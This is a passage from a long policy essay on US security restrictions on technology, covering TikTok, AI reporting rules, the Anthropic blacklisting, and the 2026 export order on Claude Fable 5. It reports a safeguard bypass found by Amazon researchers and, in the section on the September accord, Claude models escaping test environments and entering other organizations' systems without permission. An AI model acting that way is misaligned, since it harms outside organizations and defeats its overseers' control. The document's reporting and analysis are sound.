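The fear of manipulated videos was a more awkward justification for the law, since a government that objects to how an app selects content may be objecting to the content itself. The Court avoided the issue by finding that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone. The law's challengers argued that its ban on cooperating over the algorithm looked like a rule about content. The Court accepted the government's answer that ByteDance trained the algorithm in China on American users' data and had declined to stop. Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that the Court had not endorsed the manipulation argument, writing, "One man's 'covert content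 manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

TikTok could collect a user's location, private messages and typing rhythms and, with permission, the phone's whole contact list, including details of people who had never used the app. The company did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had easier ways to get what it wanted.

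The strongest objection to the law was that the public record did not show that China had taken any data through TikTok, only that it had the power and a motive to do so. In December 2022 ByteDance had admitted that employees used TikTok data to track journalists while looking for the source of leaks. That proved that people inside the company could misuse the data, but they had done so for the company's own purposes.

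The Court answered that judges must give "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", because legislators often have to act before complete evidence exists. It said that even if China had not yet used ByteDance in this way, the challengers had given no reason to doubt that the forecast was a reasonable inference from substantial evidence, including Chinese law and China's long effort to collect large sets of data on Americans.

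The Court took China's record of collecting data by other means as evidence that China wanted the kind of data TikTok could supply. TikTok could cite the same record to argue that closing one app would make little difference. Gorsuch partly shared this doubt and wrote that a determined adversary might replace one lost surveillance app with another, but he thought that concerned the law's wisdom, not its constitutionality.

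The Court's test is easier for a government to meet than it may sound. The justices found only that Congress could reasonably fear Chinese spying through TikTok, not that such spying was likely. The challengers had suggested disclosure rules, limits on sharing data, and the security agreement that ByteDance had offered, but the Court said the government had latitude to choose and did not have to use the mildest remedy that might work. It also said Congress could single out TikTok even though other apps collected similar data.

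The government had submitted classified material that TikTok and its lawyers could not see, but the Court said in a footnote that it relied only on the public record. Gorsuch wrote that the justices had "no business considering the government's secret evidence here." A future government can therefore cite the case to defend relying on a forecast, but not to justify withholding evidence from the other side. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at anyone else would need a separate inquiry.

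### A year without enforcement

The ban took effect on 19 January 2025. Trump, who had earlier tried to ban TikTok himself, returned to office the next day and told the Justice Department not to enforce it. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the President certified to Congress that a sale was making progress. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) lists four earlier delays, the last running to 16 December, and adds a fifth of 120 days from 25 September. Together the five delays cover slightly more than a year.

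App stores needed assurance that a later government would not fine them. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google, Microsoft and others, and the Justice Department told Apple that it had broken no law and that the United States was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls this a radical theory of presidential power, under which a president can nullify Congress's decisions on foreign affairs whenever they are inconvenient.

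The September order also approved a deal, which closed in January 2026, under which a new American joint venture now runs the app in the United States. The order requires the venture to keep sensitive user data with an American cloud company and to retrain the algorithm under the supervision of "trusted security partners". ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion. That is just below the 20% at which the 2024 law treats a foreign stake as control. Three investors (Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund) together hold 45%.

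It is less clear that the deal ended the operational relationship, which the law requires. Reuters reported in September 2025 that ByteDance would keep TikTok's American business operations and give up control of the app's data, content and algorithm. In March 2026 investors in competing companies sued. They allege in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that ByteDance can still take Americans' data and push propaganda at them. A whistleblower later approached their lawyers about joining the case. These claims come from people with money at stake, and no court had publicly tested them when the motion was filed.

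The government has declared TikTok safe enough for its own phones. Congress banned the app from federal devices in 2022, with no exception for a sale. In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the ban no longer applied, because it read "owned by" ByteDance to mean that ByteDance had a controlling stake. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocks this reading in its headline as a claim that "owned" no longer means "owned". The reading is defensible in company law, but the Department relied on a letter from the joint venture's own lawyer to find that the security risks had gone. Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, formally withdrew the guidance that had kept TikTok off federal devices, but a House committee had called the venture's security chief to testify in September, according to The News International's *TikTok chief security officer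 to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (2026).

### What the delay says about the danger

The long delay does not prove that the danger was imaginary. If Chinese intelligence collected TikTok data in 2025, the public would probably not know. A president might also believe in the danger and still prefer not to anger 170 million users. The threat of a ban did produce a change of ownership, which years of negotiation had not.

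The orders that delayed enforcement left ByteDance in control of TikTok while buyers negotiated, which makes it hard to believe that the government considered the danger urgent. Officials who thought China might be compiling blackmail files on millions of Americans would have had reason to demand interim protections, or at least to explain why another few months were safe.

The courts also had little chance to make the President act on Congress's forecast, because the 2024 law leaves enforcement to the Attorney General and the companies that would have paid the fines did not want it enforced. A court can consider whether a fear is reasonable before a restriction begins, but it has no simple way to make a government keep acting on that fear. Officials with the discretion to restrict a product based on a forecast can also use that discretion to set the restriction aside without making a new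 forecast.

The apparent urgency also hurt the quality of the ruling. Because the ban was due to start on 19 January, the justices heard the case on 10 January and decided it a week later. Gorsuch complained that he could not "profess the kind of certainty I would like" about the arguments or the record. The government then did not enforce the law for a year, but the hurried precedent on predictive judgments remained in force.

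## AI models: from reporting duties to an eighteen-day ban

The first American security rule aimed at AI models required companies to report on them but did not restrict the models. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the Commerce Department, explain how they protected the model's weights from theft, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

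An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 calculations, and 25,000 would need about four months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took roughly a fifth of that number. Officials had set the threshold just above the level of existing models so that it would cover the next generation.

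The threshold had the same weakness as the old speed limits on exported computers, because engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update it regularly. The department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a rule that September to make them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No court had ruled on whether a law about defence production covered commercial chatbots.

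Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the repeal removed a tool for finding the kind of danger that alarmed officials in 2026. The loss may have mattered less than the article suggests, since Anthropic, for one, kept giving government testers early access to its models. But that access was voluntary, and voluntary arrangements cover only the companies that choose to take part.

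### A licence for model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration moved from requiring reports to requiring licences. Its Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales almost worldwide, also required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models to most countries. The licence requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, unless their developers had published the weights, since anyone could already download them.

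Model weights suit export control fairly well because they are a file that a foreign government could copy and use without the developer's knowledge. Ordinary users never receive the file, so the rule would have left foreigners free to use American models over the internet.

Commerce dropped the control on model weights, along with the rest of the rule, in May 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department complained that the rule would have "stifled American innovation and saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements". Thirteen months later, the department imposed a much broader control on two models from one company.

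### The Pentagon blacklists an American supplier

Before that, the Pentagon used a security power against the same company, Anthropic, because it wanted fewer limits on a model. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

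Hegseth relied partly on a procurement statute that Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, identifies as section 3252 of Title 10. Congress wrote it to guard against an adversary sabotaging or subverting a military system, for example by hiding a back door in a component. Anthropic had acted openly, stating its conditions during a dispute over terms.

The government's better argument was that a supplier able to change or withdraw a model might do so during an operation. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. That is a reasonable thing for an army to want, but the Pentagon could have met much of the need through contract terms or by buying from another supplier.

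Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures and in August ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Her opinion, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the record behind the government's justification as "slim."

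The other case concerned a parallel designation under a different law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Both decisions can be in force at once because they apply different statutes, but they still differ on how much a government must show before it treats a domestic supplier as a danger. Nearly every company that sells software as an online service can alter the product or stop providing it, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply far beyond AI.

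### A classified threshold and a voluntary review

By May 2026 US officials wanted access to new AI models before their public release. That month Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to provide it, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would evaluate the models.

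Trump also had a draft executive order that would have allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, but he postponed it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order he signed on 2 June reduced the limit to 30 days, which Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the industry's "latest victory".

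*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for how well AI models can hack, and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model qualified, give officials access to it, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer.

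A test of hacking ability is a better guide to danger than a count of training calculations. It would cover a small model that hacks well and exempt a huge one that doesn't. Keeping the test secret may also stop developers from tuning a model to score just under the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. However, a developer could work out for itself whether it had passed 10^26 calculations. Under the 2026 order it has to ask the government, and outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

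Trump's order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden found no penalty for staying out of the framework, but warned that a company that did so might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

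The refusal limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorizes. Another clause preserves the powers that departments already have by law, including the Commerce Department's export powers, which it used ten days later.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, which use it to defend their own systems. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like dangerous hacking.

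Government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who told Reuters that officials had approved the model's release. On 10 June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models and government power to block unsafe ones.

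Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to officials.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Commerce had used the same kind of private notice to stop Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. The letter took effect at once and required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by Spencer Fane, the law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order, says that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

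The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But the term "foreign person" includes people living in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. That evening it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials the next day, and on 16 June Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic House members sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.

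### Partial relief, then withdrawal

The government first eased the ban on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, in which Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. This applied only to Mythos 5, and Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had stronger safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

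The order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the models. They could easily vet a short list of American companies that run critical infrastructure, but anyone with an account could use Fable 5.

OpenAI faced a similar restriction without an export order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. The company called this a "short-term step" and said it expected broader availability within weeks. The request fell under a framework that was supposed to be voluntary, but OpenAI complied two weeks after Commerce had shown what it could do to a company that did not cooperate.

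On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter named three commitments by the company: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity.

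Anthropic went further in its public account. It promised designated officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised staff and significant computing power for joint research. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and the system passed those to an older model.

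Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Four weeks earlier, the President had signed an order in which he refused to create any approval requirement. By September, Lutnick was satisfied with the company, saying in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "They've done what we asked." The Pentagon, however, was still defending its claim that Anthropic was a security risk.

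### Conflicting reasons for the order

Lutnick's 12 June letter gives a legal conclusion with almost no supporting facts. He wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through diversion. He required a licence for "any destination worldwide", set no end date, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain what foreign intelligence services might do with the models or cite the Amazon report as his reason.

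Officials gave other reasons outside the letter. David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic had to keep the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

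These explanations imply different remedies. If a safeguard was faulty, Anthropic could repair it. If the government needed time to protect its own computers, a repair would not have been enough, and the date for lifting the order depended on the government's progress. A risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian intelligence would have required better checks on customers. The controls ended after Anthropic had improved a safeguard and promised closer cooperation, which fits Sacks's account best.

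Anthropic said that day that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The later account added that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

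Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small and inexpensive Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but officials had the Amazon report and could have repeated the comparison. Lutnick's announcement of the withdrawal included no technical findings that contradicted it. If the tests were sound, this was a clear case of foreign availability, since a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same help from a Chinese product.

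The government had a reasonable worry beyond those particular vulnerabilities. Only Fable 5's safeguards prevented the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release. The company had also admitted that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. A small failure three days after launch was some evidence that a larger one might follow. But the same worry could apply to every model with safeguards, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

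That selectiveness, together with the Pentagon dispute, led some people to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. However, Amazon had little reason to invent a problem, since it had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. The public evidence is not enough to establish the officials' motive.

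It is also unclear how much warning Anthropic had. Sacks described a request and a refusal, but Reuters reported that the administration first contacted the company on the same Friday as the letter. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked how long officials had given the company to respond and whether they had shown it their evidence.

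### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. A provision of the 2018 export control statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a longer version of the Reuters story, describes this as the first use of that power.

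The military intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but the order covered users in Britain, Japan and everywhere else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Commerce could reply, perhaps correctly, that a ban limited to Russia would achieve little because a Russian officer can easily open an account through another country, but that reasoning would extend a rule about particular countries to all of them.

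The 2018 Act provides for consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. The House members asked whether the department had done either and, if not, why it thought it could skip them.

Commerce also had to show that a model is something export law controls. The statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some other item, as a blueprint is necessary to build an engine. Lutnick did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

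### Whether using a model is a "release"

The hardest legal question is whether a foreign national who types a prompt into Fable 5 has received an export. The deemed export rule applies only if a company releases technology to a foreign national. A foreign employee of Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights probably does receive technology. A customer sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back without seeing the model's weights, design or code.

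Past rules and advice favour Anthropic on this point. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department also treated remote use of cloud software as a service outside export control in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

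The government's best answer relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities this way without obtaining its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing so. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question a release.

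Rozenshtein has suggested that Commerce could instead control the models' answers. If a model gave a foreign user instructions necessary for building a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as technology, and the company would clearly have released it. This theory could justify blocking particular answers, but it does not easily justify an order that barred foreigners from making even harmless requests, such as asking for help with a recipe. Lutnick's letter was also about the models, not their outputs.

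Anthropic might also have argued that it had already published Fable 5. Section 734.7 of the regulations exempts software that a company has made widely available to the public. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days, but users could not copy the model or pass it on, so it was published only in a loose sense. The argument is stronger if Commerce treats use as a release, because Anthropic would then have released the model to the whole world on 9 June. The argument would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only chosen partners had received.

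Commerce avoided the problem when it restricted rented computing power in November 2026, because that rule applies to shipments of chips, which are clearly exports.

### The lawsuit and Kessler's testimony

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. Export decisions are largely exempt from the usual challenge that an agency reasoned badly, so Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The company also claimed that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from presidential sanctions.

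The controls ended a week later. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. The government therefore never had to defend its reading of "release" before a judge, and Commerce remains free to use that reading again. The hydrogen bomb case and the Dutch dispute over bird flu research ended in much the same way.

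In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments help decide on licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process. His answer describes the usual practice for such letters but does not fully address the House members' question about the separate procedure for emerging technologies.

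Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an official assessment of how dangerous it would be to let the model spread. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic did not say when the researchers reached that view, and CAISI may have thought differently on 12 June. If the researchers did consider the original safeguards that strong by then, someone else in the government must have judged the risk unacceptable.

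Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The President had declined to create a licence for new models, but Kessler, his official in charge of export controls, was telling developers they might need one if they did not volunteer.

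### The September accord

Over the summer, the leading companies disclosed that some of their models had got out of control during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents. This danger differed from the one in Lutnick's letter because it did not require a foreign spy or criminal to misuse the models.

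The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to give officials early access to its models, did not sign. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes what the signatories agreed to. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The monitoring should cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an independent outside auditor does the same.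 An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

These arrangements are sensible, and banks and other large companies already use similar ones for financial risk. An outside auditor might well notice a test environment with an open route to the internet. But the agreement creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. A company that promised audits and skipped them might conceivably face a claim for misleading its customers or investors, but no regulator could order the audits under the agreement.

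The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the measures legal force. The participants already disagreed about how much they had done. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

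## What made early restriction possible, and what it cost

The secrecy rules for nuclear weapons have lasted eighty years, while the June 2026 order against two AI models lasted eighteen days. Officials justified both on security grounds, so the framing alone cannot explain the difference. The seven cases also differ in whether there was a known enemy, how many suppliers officials had to control, what powers they already held and who paid.

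| Case | Named adversary | Chokepoint or state monopoly | Standing legal power | Who bore the cost | Organized opposition at home | Secret evidence | How long the rule held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear knowledge | Soviet Union, in practice | State owned the material and the plants | Wartime secrecy, then a new Act | Scientists, Britain, people harmed by secret tests | Some scientists, no industry | Central | Since 1946 |
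| Encryption | None in particular | American firms' large share of the software market | Arms export and patent secrecy laws | Software firms, internet users | Weak in the 1970s, strong by the 1990s | Central: intelligence gains still secret | Until 2000 for most retail products |
| Fast computers and satellites | Soviet bloc, later mainly China and Russia | A few computer makers, until clusters; none for satellites | Export law; new statute for satellites | Satellite makers above all | Manufacturers | Minor | Computer limits: three months to four years each, 1996 to 2006; satellites: 15 years |
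| Bird flu papers | None | Two research teams, two journals | None in the US; export rules in the Netherlands | Virologists | Scientists, who were divided | Some, heard before the board changed its advice | A few months |
| Advanced chips | China | ASML, TSMC, Nvidia | Export law | Chip and cloud companies | Chip companies | Some; published reasons were largely forecasts | Since 2022, with many changes |
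| Telecom equipment, TikTok, cars | China, and Russia for cars | Access to the American market | Emergency powers; new statute for TikTok | Rural carriers, taxpayers, ByteDance | TikTok and its users; carmakers narrowed their rule | Offered in court, not relied on | TikTok ban unenforced for a year; the others remain |
| AI models (June 2026 order) | China, Russia and others | One company controlled access | Export law | Anthropic and its customers | Security experts, one customer, some in Congress | Unpublished assessment | 18 days |

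### Which conditions mattered

Officials can restrict a technology without naming an enemy, although having one helps. The encryption rules covered nearly every foreign buyer, and the board that reviewed the bird flu papers had no particular attacker in mind. Still, a danger without an enemy tends to get less attention. McDonald (2024), in *Emergency measures?*, finds it puzzling that Western states made terrorism prominent on their security agendas when climate change is clearly the more fundamental threat to life. A foreign enemy also lets a government write a rule that mostly restricts foreigners. Americans could still buy fast computers and Nvidia's best chips, so few voters had a reason to object.

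Existing legal powers mattered mainly because they let governments act quickly. The Commerce Department stopped Nvidia's chip sales with one letter and Anthropic's models with another. After courts held that emergency powers did not cover TikTok, Congress took until 2024 to pass a statute that did. Congress can move faster after a scandal, as it did with satellites in 1998. A government therefore needs the power in advance only if it wants to act within days.

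A chokepoint in supply matters more to whether a restriction works than to whether a government adopts it. Officials restricted satellites even though European companies could build them, and customers turned to those companies. Limits on computers lost much of their effect once buyers could link cheap machines together. The controls on plutonium and on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines have held up better because buyers have almost no other supplier. Anthropic could switch off its two models in an evening, but it found in its own tests that less capable models could give the same help with the flaws that had alarmed officials.

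Weak domestic opposition is the closest thing to a necessary condition for early restriction. In 1946 there was no private nuclear industry, and in 2025 there were hardly any Chinese cars on American roads. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes the paper *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), calls the underlying problem the Collingridge dilemma. People disagree about how dangerous a technology is when it is new, and by the time they agree, so much depends on it that removing it is difficult and expensive. The government faced this problem with encryption. Officials wrote the rules when few civilians wanted ciphers, and lost those rules once software companies and shoppers wanted them too.

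TikTok is the main exception. Congress banned it by large majorities despite its 170 million American users, but the President then declined to enforce the ban. Security framing can sometimes overcome long-standing opposition. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) argues that security framing let the European Commission win acceptance for interventions that free-market member states had resisted for years.

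Governments do not seem to have needed secret evidence to restrict technologies early. Commerce published its reasons for the 2022 chip rule and took two rounds of comments on the car rule. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on the public record, and the bird flu board recommended publication after hearing security information. Secrecy has not been the main reason governments could adopt early restrictions, though it does make a mistaken rule harder to correct.

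Scandals and accidents often prompted rules that did little to fix what had gone wrong. The spy cases of early 1946 concerned leaks from a wartime project that was already secret. Loral's advice to Chinese rocket engineers led to controls on satellites sold to Canada, and mishandled anthrax led to a pause in experiments on influenza. Such events made people willing to accept restrictions that officials often already had in mind.

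A serious weakness of these comparisons is that all seven cases were chosen because a government restricted something. Weak opposition may be just as common among technologies that nobody restricted, so the cases cannot show that any condition is enough by itself. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) complain in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that research on securitization generally neglects the failures. Two other episodes help correct for this. In one, governments agreed that a weapon was terrible but still failed to control it together. In the other, scientists and officials restrained a technology early without any foreign enemy.

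### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that the United Nations take over the dangerous parts of nuclear energy. Its report, named after the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public administrator David Lilienthal, drew heavily on the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's ideas. It argued that inspections would not be enough. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no single country would hold most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

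Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, presented an altered version to the United Nations that June. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that his plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Washington could have learned what it wanted to know and then withdrawn.

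Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and discuss how to check compliance afterwards. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months. On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission backed Baruch's proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could veto it in the Security Council.

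Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, tried to explain such failures in his doctoral dissertation, whose abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He argued that great powers face two competing accounts of a danger. One is that the technology threatens humanity, so states should restrain themselves together, and the other is that a rival threatens the nation, so the state should get ahead. Which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe about the threat. Joint control fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

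Much of the evidence from 1946 suggests that the fear that made a national restriction popular also made an international one harder to reach. American officials thought they needed the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build his own in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's judgement forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". President Truman signed the American nuclear secrecy law in August 1946, during the failed talks. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the fight over that law took up much of the time scientists could have spent on the international plan.

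But Sears's explanation does not easily separate rivalry from a practical obstacle. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown American bombers where to find the Soviet programme. Even two governments that sincerely put humanity first would have faced that problem if they doubted each other's word. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. The explanation also risks being circular, because if historians decide which account won by looking at whether the powers cooperated, the theory only restates the result. Gromyko's recollection and Stalin's cables help because they give some evidence of what leaders wanted that is independent of the vote.

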